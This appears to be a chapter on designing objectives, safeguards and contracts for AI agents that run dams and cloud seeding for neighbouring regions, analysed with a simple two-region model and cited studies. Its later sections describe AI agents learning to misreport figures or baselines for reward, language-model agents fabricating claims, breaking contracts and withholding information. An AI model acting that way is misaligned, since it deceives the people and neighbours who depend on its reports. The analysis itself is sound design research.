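The owner of a regional agent can change what the agent maximizes, or rule out some of its actions, even if nobody changes the neighbouring agents. The options include a weight on the neighbour's results, a charge for losses, a penalty for side effects and a hard limit on harm. We can compare them using one side of the two-region model, in which the acting region chooses an effort x and gets 10x − x², while its neighbour loses 8x. Their combined result is 2x − x², which reaches its maximum of 1 at x = 1. An agent that maximizes only its own region's result picks x = 5, which makes the combined result −15.

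### A weight on the neighbour's results

The simplest change adds the neighbour's result to the agent's objective with a weight w:

10x − x² − w × 8x

The agent then does best at x = 5 − 4w, where w is the weight. A weight of 1 gives x = 1, while a weight of 0.5 gives x = 3 and a combined result of −3. At a weight of 1.25 or more, the agent does nothing. To apply the weight, the agent has to know its neighbour's results in units it can compare with its own.

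Giving a tiny weight to another agent's reward is sometimes enough to prevent a large loss to that agent. In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in a small grid world where it and a second agent each had to make a box, and both needed the only key to the factory. When the weight on the second agent's reward was below about 0.011, the first agent left with the key, scoring −24 while the second scored −123. With a slightly higher weight, it returned the key, which lowered its own score by 1 point and raised the second agent's by 90. Above a weight of 1, it let the second agent go first, which lowered its own score by 8 points and raised the second agent's by the same amount.

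Returning a key is all or nothing, whereas effort can vary by small amounts. A weight of 0.011 would lower x only from 5 to 4.96. A dam operator who can save a neighbour's planting season by releasing water a few days early may face much the same choice as the agent with the key, but deciding how many hours to seed clouds is more like choosing a level of effort.

Too much weight on one neighbour can harm another. In a second test, three agents walked to an exit, and the shortest path crossed a garden whose owner lost 20 points whenever anyone passed through. The learning agent walked around the garden when it gave the owner a weight of 1, but at a weight of 10 it spent 50 points on a fence. The fence forced the third agent to take the long way too.

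Alamdari and colleagues also wanted the agent to consider others it knows little about. They gave it a list of possible *value functions*, each of which estimates the future reward somebody could collect from a given situation, with a probability P for each. Leaving out the discount on later rewards, the agent's total is

α₁ × own reward + α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(final situation)

One variant replaces the sum with the lowest V on the list, to guard against the worst case. Another caps each V at its value when the agent started, which penalises the agent for making others worse off without rewarding it for making them better off. In one test, the agent had to leave a doll for others to play with. It left the doll near most of them under the basic version, moved it closer to whoever was furthest away under the worst-case version, and left it where it was under the capped version. Alamdari and colleagues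 did not work out how to obtain a realistic list of value functions, and they note that different agents may measure rewards on very different scales.

### What happens to a bystander

A later paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), studied assistants that count only one person's interests. It used 400 small generated grid layouts in which an assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued its own goals. The study measured *empowerment*, meaning how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the trained assistants reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27 to 96 percent of layouts, depending on the assistants' powers and objective.

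The highest and lowest rates both came from the most powerful assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The rate was 96 percent when this assistant worked towards the user's likely goal and 27 percent when it maximized the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that the first objective made the bystander's movements look like interference, while the second already allowed for a bystander moving at random. If so, a more capable regional agent won't necessarily do more harm, but its choice of objective matters more than it would for a less capable one.

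The measure could be useful for rivers because it would reflect a downstream region's loss of control over when its water arrives, which annual totals don't show.

Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that gave the user and the bystander equal weight. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new objective raised it in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly, which a region that pays for its own agent would see as worse performance. In the two-region model, a weight of 1 also cuts the acting region's own result, from 25 to 9. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* warned in 2020 that a safeguard that lowers performance may tempt developers to cut corners.

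### A charge equal to the loss

An outside authority can instead charge the acting region τ for each unit of effort, which changes its objective to

10x − x² − τx

The agent's best effort is x = 5 − τ/2, so a charge of τ = 8 gives x = 1 and a combined result of 1. The agent needs to know only the charge, but someone else has to know how much the neighbour loses from one more unit of effort.

If that person underestimates the loss and sets the charge at 4, the agent picks x = 3 and the combined result is −3. In general, an error of e in the charge changes effort by e/2 and lowers the combined result by e²/4, so doubling the error quadruples the reduction.

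The largest errors come from getting the sign of the neighbour's effect wrong. Suppose the neighbour in fact gains 2x. The combined result is then 12x − x², which peaks at 36 when x = 6, and the right policy is to pay the acting region 2 per unit. A charge of 8 per unit still gives x = 1 and a combined result of 11, compared with 35 under no charge.

If the authority can't tell whether the neighbour will lose or gain, the best charge per unit is the neighbour's expected loss. Suppose a loss of 8 per unit and a gain of 2 per unit are equally likely. The expected loss is then 3, and a charge of 3 gives x = 3.5 and an average combined result of 12.25, compared with 6 for a charge of 8 and 10 for no charge. But the neighbour still loses 28 half the time. Knowing the actual loss or gain before acting would raise the average to 18.5, so a measurement that revealed it would be worth up to 6.25 each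 time.

At x = 1 the acting region pays 8, which fully compensates its neighbour if the neighbour receives the money, but not at all if it goes to a national treasury. A weight in the agent's objective produces the same effort without any payment.

### A penalty for side effects

Researchers who study side effects usually know even less about who might suffer. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the standard approach, which subtracts a penalty for changing the world:

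R(s) − λ × d(s, b)

R is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, b is the baseline state, and d measures the difference between the two states. λ sets how much that difference matters. The designer doesn't have to list the neighbours or find out what they want.

The weakness of a penalty based on the size of a change is that a small change can do more harm than a large one. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a chemical plant penalized for the mass of its waste switches to a process that makes less waste, most of it toxic. Likewise, a cloud-seeding program penalized for each millimetre of change in rainfall would take 5 millimetres from a field at planting time rather than add 6 to a forest.

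A penalty on change also discourages good side effects. In the two-region model, with λ = 1 and a penalty equal to the size of the neighbour's gain or loss, the agent picks x = 1 when the neighbour loses 8x. When the neighbour gains 2x, the agent picks x = 4, and the combined result is 32, compared with 35 without a penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) avoids this by penalizing only changes for the worse, but its agent still has no reason to increase the neighbour's gain.

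Weather poses a harder problem because it is chaotic. Lindner and colleagues point out that almost any action in a chaotic system leads to a different state from inaction, so the penalty discourages every action. Suppose that any seeding causes harmless changes in rainfall that measure 20 on the penalty's scale, on top of the real loss of 8x. With λ = 1, the agent does nothing. As the designer lowers λ, the agent keeps doing nothing until λ is about 0.48 and then jumps to an effort of about 3.1, so no value of λ gives x = 1.

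One approach is to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, instead of comparing two single runs. A seeding program could run many forecasts with seeding and many without, from slightly different starting conditions, so that most of the chaotic differences average out. Lindner and colleagues knew of no working method based on this idea in 2021.

The designer can also let an automatic rule set λ, the weight on the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method that raises λ after each harm and lowers it after harmless actions, so that the long-run rate of harm stays within a chosen target. A rule like this needs prompt reports of harm, so it would suit rivers better than cloud seeding.

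### A limit on the probability of harm

A hard limit leaves the agent's objective alone and restricts its choices:

maximize 10x − x², subject to P(neighbour's loss > L) ≤ p

Suppose L is 8, and each unit of effort causes the neighbour a loss of 4 with a probability of 70 percent, 8 with 25 percent and 16 with 5 percent. The agent can raise its effort x to 0.5 if p is 1 percent, to 1 if p is 5 percent and to 2 if p is 30 percent. In each case it goes to the limit, because it gains nothing by stopping earlier.

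The limit depends on the probabilities of rare large losses, which are the hardest to estimate. It also treats a loss of 9 the same as a loss of 900. Risk accumulates across operators with separate limits. If 20 operators each have an independent 5 percent chance of exceeding their loss limit, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent.

Charges and limits have different effects when circumstances change. Suppose a drought raises the acting region's gain from 10 to 14 per unit. Under a charge of 8, effort rises to 3 and the combined result is 9, but the neighbour's loss rises from 8 to 24. Under a fixed limit of 8 on the loss, effort stays at 1 and the combined result is 5. The neighbour would prefer the limit, especially if it doesn't receive the charge.

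Designers also have to decide whether the agent's task or the limit on harm comes first. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) puts a limit on harm to others first, and the agent pursues its own goal within that limit. The paper contrasts this with an earlier method that puts the task first and reduces side effects only as far as a permitted loss of performance allows. If the agent in the two-region model may give up a tenth of its best result, the earlier method lowers its effort to about 3.4 and reduces the neighbour's loss from 40 to 27. If the neighbour's loss is first limited to 8, the neighbour loses 8.

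The next table compares the designs when the neighbour loses 8x and when it gains 2x. "Measured" means the agent receives a correct measurement of the effect.

| Design | Effort, loss of 8x | Combined result | Effort, gain of 2x | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −15 | 5 | 35 |
| Fixed charge of 4 | 3 | −3 | 3 | 27 |
| Fixed charge of 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Weight of 1 on the measured effect | 1 | 1 | 6 | 36 |
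| Penalty on any measured change | 1 | 1 | 4 | 32 |
| Penalty on measured losses only | 1 | 1 | 5 | 35 |
| Limit of 8 on the measured loss | 1 | 1 | 5 | 35 |

If the effect on neighbours is measured correctly, every design works reasonably well whether that effect is harmful or beneficial, so the quality of the measurement matters more than the choice of design. For cloud seeding, the agent would have to rely on a forecast of the effect, and a wrong forecast would cause the same errors as a fixed charge.

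### A rainfall objective with a term for each neighbour

A program that weakens storms could count each neighbouring area j separately by maximizing

v × C − Σ (aⱼ × Uⱼ + bⱼ × Dⱼ)

C is the rain, in millimetres, that the agent removes from the target area, and v is the value of removing one millimetre. Uⱼ is the increase in rain in area j and Dⱼ is the decrease, so at least one of them is always zero. The harm from each extra millimetre is aⱼ, which is negative where people want rain, and the harm from each lost millimetre is bⱼ.

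Suppose v is 3. The district to the north is already waterlogged, so a is 4 and b is 0. The district to the east is dry, so a is −1 and b is 2. The districts are the same size, and the program has three plans to choose from.

| Plan | Rain removed from target | Change in north | Change in east | Average change | Average size of change | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 mm | +20 mm | −20 mm | 0 | 20 mm | −30 |
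| 2 | 30 mm | +15 mm | 0 | +7.5 mm | 7.5 mm | 30 |
| 3 | 20 mm | 0 | +15 mm | +7.5 mm | 7.5 mm | 75 |

A program that penalized only the average change would choose plan 1, which floods one district and dries out the other. Averaging the sizes of the changes, regardless of sign, would rule out plan 1 but make plans 2 and 3 look equally harmful, so the program would choose plan 2 for its larger cut. It would choose plan 3 only with the separate terms. Averaging over the whole globe, as Ueyama and colleagues did, would hide the harm to neighbours even more.

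The harm from a millimetre changes from day to day, so somebody has to update aⱼ and bⱼ as the soil dries or the rivers rise. The neighbours are best placed to supply these numbers, but they have a reason to exaggerate them.

A climate experiment shows the same problem with averages on a larger scale. Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, warmed the oceans in an atmospheric model by 4 °C. They then used a program to choose how much to cool five bands of ocean to return land temperatures to normal. When the objective included only the average land temperature, the program concentrated the cooling at the equator and turned an excess of tropical rain into a shortage of similar size. When the objective also included differences between places, the program spread the cooling more widely. This made the remaining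 error in equatorial rain almost ten times smaller and took about 10 percent more effort.

Neither objective included rain. Rain recovered in the second case because it is closely linked to the pattern of temperature in the model. That link may not hold for a single storm. A program meant to protect a neighbour's rain should include that rain in its objective.

### Who calculates what would have happened

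An objective that puts weight on the neighbour's total result needs no baseline, because the agent can compare whole outcomes. But penalties, limits and charges for measured losses all depend on a change, so somebody has to choose the baseline for measuring it.

According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), research on side effects often compares an agent's effects with what would happen if it did nothing. For a dam, the result depends on what "nothing" means. If 100 units of water flow into the reservoir and the operator releases 60, the neighbour has lost 40 units compared with a river without a dam, but gained 60 compared with a dam whose gates stay shut. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing can also be dangerous, for example when an agent is driving a car on a highway.

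The baseline's starting date also affects what the agent does. If the baseline assumes that the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work to get back to it. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls, and then puts it back. Similarly, a dam program might hold back a flood on Monday and release it on Tuesday to restore the river's natural total. If the baseline is reset at each step, earlier withdrawals no longer count, so the program has no incentive to return water it took last month. A better baseline for a dam may be an operating schedule that both regions accepted beforehand.

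If the acting region must pay its neighbour for measured losses, it can gain a great deal by shifting the baseline. With an accurate baseline, it chooses effort x = 1, pays 8 and keeps 1. If its software underestimates the neighbour's undisturbed rain by an amount worth 10, the first 10 of any loss is not counted. The region then raises its effort only to 1.25, but it pays nothing and keeps 10.9. If the software instead attributes half of every loss to natural variation, the region chooses x = 3, pays 12 and keeps 9, while its neighbour loses 12 after compensation. The first error would be harder to notice because effort rises much less.

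This can happen without anyone intending it. If a program learns the baseline as well as the policy, errors that favour the program raise its reward, so training may reinforce them. A baseline taken from past records has a similar flaw. If it is the average delivery over the last five years, a region that delivers 90 units a year instead of 100 over that period lowers its later obligation by 10 units.

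The obvious safeguard is for someone other than the owner to run the baseline forecast and store it before the agent acts. The agent could also do nothing on some suitable days, chosen at random, so that both regions can compare the forecasts with the rain that fell. This check would take a long time. If the typical forecast error is half the average rainfall, then even after 100 such days the estimate of the forecast's bias would be off by more than about 5 percent of average rainfall roughly a third of the time.

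### Adding up the results of different regions

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) proposes that an agent should pursue its goals in a way that helps to maximize the welfare of the whole group. That requires a rule for combining the results of different regions, and the usual rules can lead to different choices.

| Plan | Rich region | Poor region | Sum of gains | Income of the poorer region | Product of gains |
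|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +50 | −15 | 35 | 5 | Not allowed |
| 2 | +20 | +5 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| 3 | +6 | +12 | 18 | 32 | 72 |

An agent that maximizes the sum selects plan 1, which takes three-quarters of the poor region's income. The rich region could pay the poor one 20 and still gain 30. Compared with plan 2, the rich region would then be better off and the poor region equally well off. But, as with the city and the farmers, the agent has no reason to arrange the payment.

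The rule of helping the worst-off region as much as possible selects plan 3. This protects the poor region, but it puts no limit on how much other regions can lose. If a fourth plan gave the poor region 12.1 and the rich one nothing, the rule would select it, giving up 6 to gain 0.1. The rule also requires a common scale for deciding which region is worst off.

Maximizing the product of the regions' gains leads to plan 2. This objective doesn't need a common scale, because measuring one region's gains in a different currency multiplies every product by the same number. It does need a baseline, and it rules out any plan that leaves a region worse off than the baseline. It doesn't account for how poor a region is at the start, so a region that an old dam has already impoverished gets no extra weight.

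Water supply varies from year to year, so the designer must also decide whether the agent should score the average supply, or score each year's supply and then average the scores. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) draw this distinction in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*. If a town needs 40 units a year and receives 80 and 0 in alternate years, an agent that scores only the average would rate the supply as sufficient, even though the town runs dry every other year.

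### A right not to be harmed, and the trouble with a veto

One response to plan 1 is to give every region a right not to be harmed without its consent. The people in the poor region didn't agree to lose three-quarters of their income, and a larger gain elsewhere doesn't give them a reason to accept it. The right also protects them against errors in the estimated gains and losses. Monetary estimates tend to undervalue losses to people who have little to spend, and the region that benefits often makes the estimates. With such a right, the rich region could still carry out plan 1, but it would have to offer the poor region enough to get its agreement.

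A veto for every neighbour is a much stronger version of this right, and it would probably block most weather interventions. If each neighbour has an independent 10 percent chance of losing something, or of believing that it will, the chance that nobody objects is 35 percent with ten neighbours and 12 percent with 20. A veto also lets neighbours hold out for more than their losses. If a project earns 50 and costs each of ten neighbours 1, 40 is left after compensating them all, and any one of them can demand most of it. Their combined demands can easily exceed what the project is worth.

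Studies of solar geoengineering, such as the sunshade that Weitzman considered, suggest that somebody would nearly always have grounds to object. *A multi-model assessment of regional climate disparities caused by solar geoengineering* (2014) found that all but one climate model had at least one region where no amount of dimming brought rainfall closer to its preindustrial level. *Conducting more inclusive solar geoengineering research* (2021) points out that the region made worse off differs between models, so it would be hard to know in advance whom to compensate.

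Moreno-Cruz, Ricke and Keith (2011), in *A Simple Model to Account for Regional Inequalities*, found that the best scheme for rainfall could offset 97 percent of the changes in rainfall when they weighted regions by population. A population-weighted sum could approve such a scheme at the expense of a region with few people, whereas a veto could block it. Heyen, Wiertz and Irvine (2015), in *Regional disparities in SRM impacts*, point out that such studies treat any departure from a past climate as damage, although regions may prefer different climates.

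A narrower right might keep most of the protection. Neighbours could refuse losses above a stated size and receive compensation for smaller ones, and in an emergency such as a flood the acting region could go ahead and pay afterwards. The agent would then have a hard limit on the neighbour's loss and a charge for losses below it. The limit would also reduce the damage when the charge is too low. With a charge of 4 and a true loss of 8 per unit, the agent picks x = 3, but a limit of 16 on the neighbour's loss would stop it at x = 2 and raise the combined result from −3 to 0. This works only if the loss is measured separately from the estimate behind the charge. An agent that used the same wrong estimate of 4 per unit for both would calculate that the limit allowed x = 4, and would still pick x = 3.

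## Coordination between agents that serve different regions

A region that builds a limit or a weight into its own agent can later remove it. Its neighbours get more lasting protection only if several regions commit together. These regions can put one coordinator in charge of the whole basin or air mass, let separate agents exchange messages, or bind separate agents by an agreement.

| | One coordinator | Separate agents with messages | Separate agents under a binding agreement |
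|---|---|---|---|
| Authority given up | Each government hands over its gates or aircraft | None | Each keeps its controls but accepts payments or penalties for certain actions |
| Information needed | All the water data, and what water is worth to each region | Forecasts and planned actions | Whatever shows who did what |
| If one region leaves | The plan for the others no longer works | The others lose its warnings | Payments stop, and the region loses any deposit |

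A coordinator can usually reach the highest total, as it did in the office tasks of Paliskara and colleagues, but it also does the most damage when it fails. Suppose it keeps a downstream reservoir low in spring because an upstream one is holding the summer's water. If the upstream government takes back control of its gates in June, the downstream region has less water than if it had planned alone. Messages between agents are the easiest arrangement to accept, but they don't change what an upstream region gains by holding water back.

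Participation in a coordinator can also be voluntary. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a *mediator*, which acts only for players who delegate to it and announces its plan in advance. In one of their games, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A mediator can promise to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect for anyone who delegates alone, so that nobody loses by delegating. But the mediator has to be able to hurt a player who stays out, and it can't hurt an upstream region by operating dams downstream.

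### Payments that agents accept before they play

Binding agreements can work when one region harms another but not the reverse, because they can include payments. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let learning agents sign contracts. One agent proposes how much reward will move between the agents for each action in each situation. These payments always sum to zero, and the contract takes effect only if every agent accepts. The agents can still choose any action, but the contract changes the reward for each one.

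In the simplest example, two agents lose 1 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Under the contract, a defector pays the other agent 1.5, so if only one defects, each loses 1.5. Each agent then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

The same method works in the one-way case from the last section, where region A gets 10x − x² from its effort x and region B loses 8x. Without a contract, A picks x = 5, which leaves A with 25 and B with −40. A contract could make A pay B 8 per unit of effort, while B pays A a fixed sum for signing. A would then pick x = 1 and have 1 left after paying B, so it signs only if the sum is at least 24. B signs if the sum is at most 40. Whoever writes the contract gets the whole gain of 16, because B would offer 24 and A would ask for 40.

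Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if contracts can cover every situation and action, the agents always reach the highest possible total reward in equilibrium, but only the agent that proposes the contract ends up better off. If two or more agents can make proposals, the total may fall short of that maximum. Designers can limit the payments to make the result fairer, though this may lower the total.

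The proof also assumes that all the agents can see the full situation and that the contract provides a way to identify which agent deviated. Gauges above and below a dam come close to providing this information for a river, but nothing comparable exists for rain downwind of a seeded cloud.

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games, including the apple field and the river-cleaning game. Contracts in the apple field required an agent that picked an apple from a thin patch to transfer up to 10 units of reward to the others. In the cleaning game, an agent received up to 0.2 units from the others for each piece of waste it removed. Ordinary training was enough in the simple games but often not in the harder ones. The agents did better when they first practised under random contracts and then learned to propose and accept contracts themselves.

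With that training, agents with contracts did at least as well as a trained coordinator in nearly all versions of the three harder games, and often much better. This doesn't show that contracts are better in principle, because the coordinator had to learn from a far larger set of combined actions. The researchers also wrote the contract terms by hand, so they had already worked out that the contracts should penalise picking from thin patches.

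### Contracts between language-model agents

Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in four games to compare contracts with other ways of encouraging cooperation. They scored payoffs on a scale from 0 percent, when everyone defects, to 100 percent, when everyone cooperates. The models averaged 7 percent with no help, 23 to 32 percent when they could see a new partner's record, 59 percent when they kept meeting the same partner, 70 percent with mediators and 80 percent with contracts.

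Contracts didn't benefit all the models equally. A version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114 percent, more than it would have received if everyone had cooperated, while the older GPT-4o averaged 45 percent. A region with a weaker agent might therefore sign a contract that mostly benefits its neighbour.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested unequal positions more directly. Two agents cross a board by paying coloured chips, and on some boards one agent can finish alone while the other needs its help, somewhat as a downstream region depends on one upstream. Agents did poorly on these boards, but contracts they negotiated themselves could improve cooperation more than ordinary trading did. In some versions, software carried out the agreed transfers automatically. In another, a language model read the whole negotiation at each turn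 and judged whether the contract covered the move. Two governments using such a judge would first have to agree on whose model to use.

### What would enforce a contract between states

In *Get It in Writing*, an agent can't break a contract because the payments are built into its reward. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents that are able to break their contracts. Two agents negotiated a catering contract and then had to carry it out over several weeks while prices changed, food spoiled and deliveries were lost. The agents broke contracts with cooperative partners in 16 to 90 percent of runs. Instructions or institutional incentives against breaking contracts cut this to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, but also significantly reduced the agents' earnings.

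Uncertainty made the contracts worse. In one highly unpredictable setting, only three of nine pairings of models agreed on terms that benefited both sides. The agents also left out clauses covering bad luck unless told to include them, which is a serious omission in any agreement about rain or river flow.

States face much the same problem as these agents, because a court can rule against a government but can't open its dams. A deposit might help. Suppose A leaves money with a bank that both sides trust, and the bank pays it to B if A exceeds an effort of 1. In an ordinary year A would gain 16 by going back to 5, so a deposit of 20 is enough to deter it. In a drought that raises A's gain from 10 to 14 per unit, A would gain 36 by breaking the agreement, which is more than the deposit it would lose. A larger deposit would deter A in a drought too, but A might then refuse to sign.

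### Regions that negotiate over the climate

The most developed simulation of learning agents that negotiate for regions is about climate change. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2022) introduced RICE-N, a model of the world economy and climate. Every five simulated years, each region negotiates and then sets its savings, emission cuts, imports and tariffs. The regions are fictitious, but the researchers fitted the model to real data.

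In the basic protocol, each region offers every other region an emission cut and states the cut it wants in return. The other region accepts or refuses. Each region must then cut emissions by at least the largest amount it agreed to in any deal, because the software blocks smaller cuts. Temperatures rose less with these negotiations than without them.

A later paper with the same title, *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025), added a climate club, whose members adopt a common minimum cut and put tariffs on outsiders. Both protocols significantly reduced warming, with a small drop in production. In an earlier competition based on RICE-N, the club limited warming by 2100 to 2.09 °C, compared with 4.43 °C without negotiation (*AI For Global Climate Cooperation 2023 Competition Proceedings*, 2023).

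Renting, Wozny and colleagues (2023), who proposed the club, also wrote the most damaging critique of the simulation. They found in *AI4GCC* that the basic protocol worked better after a single training game than after long training. This happens because the protocol binds each region to the largest cut it has accepted. With 27 regions, each region is party to 52 offers. If untrained regions choose among ten levels at random and accept half of all offers, 93 percent of them will be bound to the highest level. The team deliberately used this flaw in its winning entry for the competition's first track.

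Renting and colleagues also found that a tariff didn't reduce the reward of the region it targeted, and slightly reduced the reward of the region that imposed it. The club's low warming in 2023 is therefore poor evidence that tariffs persuade regions to cooperate. Jiralerspong and Gidel (2023) point out in *Consumption and the Challenges of Multi-Agent RL* that the agents earn reward only from consumption, so training raised their reward while often worsening the scores for climate and production.

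Wozny and Jiralerspong later co-wrote the 2025 paper, which may have fixed some of these faults. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes that paper's club as self-sustaining in the cases tested. The survey also repeats a warning that uniform tariffs can act as a carbon tax on developing regions unless those regions receive money or technology in return.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (Moll-Elsborg, Lassen and Pereira, 2026) replaced the blocked actions with fines for broken promises. Four identical agents made deals about methane over 70 simulated years. The table gives the range over three runs at each level of fine, with medium climate damage. Total cost combines climate damage with the cost of preventing it, and commitments are on a scale from 0 to 1.

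| Fine | Total cost | Highest average commitment by any agent | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2–89.5 | Not reported | 1.54–1.56 °C |
| Low | 85.1–85.9 | 0.68 | 1.47–1.48 °C |
| Medium | 85.3–85.6 | 0.83 | 1.47 °C |
| High | 85.7–88.5 | 0.32 | 1.47–1.48 °C |

Agents broke some promises under the low fine and none under the two higher fines. They promised much less under the highest fine, which supports the worry about large deposits. But warming was about the same at all three levels, so heavy fines seem to have reduced the agents' promises more than their actual emission cuts, though three runs are too few to be sure.

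Climate negotiations are easier than negotiations over rivers in one respect. A region that emits carbon warms itself along with everyone else, whereas an upstream region can take water without harming itself.

### A procedure for a single intervention

Regions could agree on a procedure for individual dam operations and cloud-seeding flights without settling who owns the water. Each of the six steps below has at least a partial precedent.

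| Step | Dam | Cloud seeding | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior notice | Release plan a week ahead | Place, time and dose before take-off | The 1975 agreement between the United States and Canada |
| Shared forecast | One inflow forecast for both sides | Rain forecasts with and without seeding | Federal forecasts on the Colorado |
| Agreed baseline | A schedule both sides accepted | The forecast without seeding, stored beforehand | The Columbia River Treaty's formulas |
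| Independent measurement | Gauges that both sides can read | Flight logs and joint rain stations | The Indus treaty's exchange of daily records, though each side did its own measuring |
| Threshold for suspension | A minimum flow at the border | A flood warning or soaked ground next door | Lake Powell's minimum levels and the published conditions for the Toyama Bay flights |
| Compensation | Payment by volume and season | A fixed payment per flight | The Columbia River Treaty for dams, and nothing comparable for seeding |

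A registry could make notices of seeding easier to find and compare. Lee (2016), in *Rain-Making, International Disputes, and Creation of an Event Registry*, proposed a voluntary international registry in which countries would report the scope and intensity of each seeding event, the chemical used, and the rain that followed in the target and adjacent areas. Lee based the idea on an article of ENMOD, the 1977 treaty against hostile weather modification. In that article, the parties promise the fullest possible exchange of information on peaceful uses, but little exchange seems to have followed.

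The registry would be more useful if it also stored a forecast made before each flight and listed the days when operators considered seeding but didn't do it. The baseline records that Kyrgyz experts called for during the Kazakh dispute would not be enough to separate the effect of seeding from other changes, since glaciers there are shrinking regardless of seeding. They would still be worth having, particularly if the countries kept them jointly. Uzbekistan has been testing ground-based seeding since 2023, according to RFE/RL, so future disputes may involve more than one operator.

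The rule for suspending cloud seeding shouldn't depend on measured rain. Suppose flights stop whenever a neighbour's seasonal rain falls 20 percent below the forecast, and forecasts typically miss by 20 percent. If seeding has no effect, the rule will stop flights in about 16 percent of seasons. If seeding takes 2 percent of the neighbour's rain, that figure rises only to about 18 percent. A flood warning in the neighbouring region is a better trigger because both sides can see it at once and nobody has to prove what caused it.

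Compensation raises the same problem, so the table lists a fixed payment per flight, since both sides can count flights. The payment could equal the best estimate of the average loss and change as the evidence improves. It might be close to zero, and some neighbours would no doubt reject it as an insult.

### Lessons from commons that lasted

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight features that these systems tended to share:

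- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
- rules that suit local conditions
- a say in changing the rules for most of the people they affect
- monitors who answer to the users or are users themselves
- sanctions that start small and grow with repeated offences
- cheap and quick ways to settle disputes
- outside governments that respect the users' right to organize
- for large systems, several layers of organization

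The procedure does well on monitoring, and payments that vary with the season help fit the rules to local conditions. Boundaries are clear on a river, but for rain the affected neighbours change with the wind. It is harder to give the people affected a say in the rules. A ministry may negotiate an agent's rules without asking the farmers on either side. A basin commission with local water-user groups beneath it would come closer to what Ostrom found. The agents in Rehm's simulated fishery passed their own rules, but the game itself enforced them.

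Sanctions carry over least well from irrigation communities to states. An irrigation community can fine a farmer who takes water out of turn and raise the fine the next time. Nobody can fine a state that hasn't agreed to be fined, and a downstream state is often too weak to retaliate. There is also no government above the states to back up their rules.

The regions could instead agree to restrict the software in stages. After a first breach, the operator might have to publish its plans every hour. After a second, officials from both sides might have to approve any large change in releases. The state could still override these restrictions, but the neighbour, unlike Sudan in 2020, would be able to see that it had.

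### When the agent doing the reporting gains from a false report

If false inflow figures let an upstream agent keep more water, training can reinforce them, just as it can reinforce a convenient baseline. The agent can therefore learn to report false figures without being told to lie. Language-model agents already do something similar, and Paliskara and colleagues list fabricated claims among the faults of their agent teams.

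An agent may also stop sharing useful information when its interests diverge from its neighbour's. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026), one learning agent sold information to another. The seller promised useful information at a high price while their interests were reasonably close, but stopped offering it once their interests diverged far enough. An upstream operator that supplies good forecasts in wet years might similarly stop in a drought, when its neighbour needs them most.

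Fines can deter false reports only if someone has a reasonable chance of catching them. Suppose an agent gains 50 by under-reporting, and audits catch one false report in five. If an agent that is caught must return the 50 and pay a fine, the fine must exceed 200 to make lying unprofitable. If audits catch two in five, the fine only has to exceed 75. Better audits may be easier to negotiate than heavier fines, because heavy fines can discourage regions from making commitments at all.

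The downstream region may also exaggerate its losses, so it is probably safest to keep both agents out of the reporting. Gauges and flight trackers can send their readings straight to both governments and to a third party, which stores them before either agent can change them.
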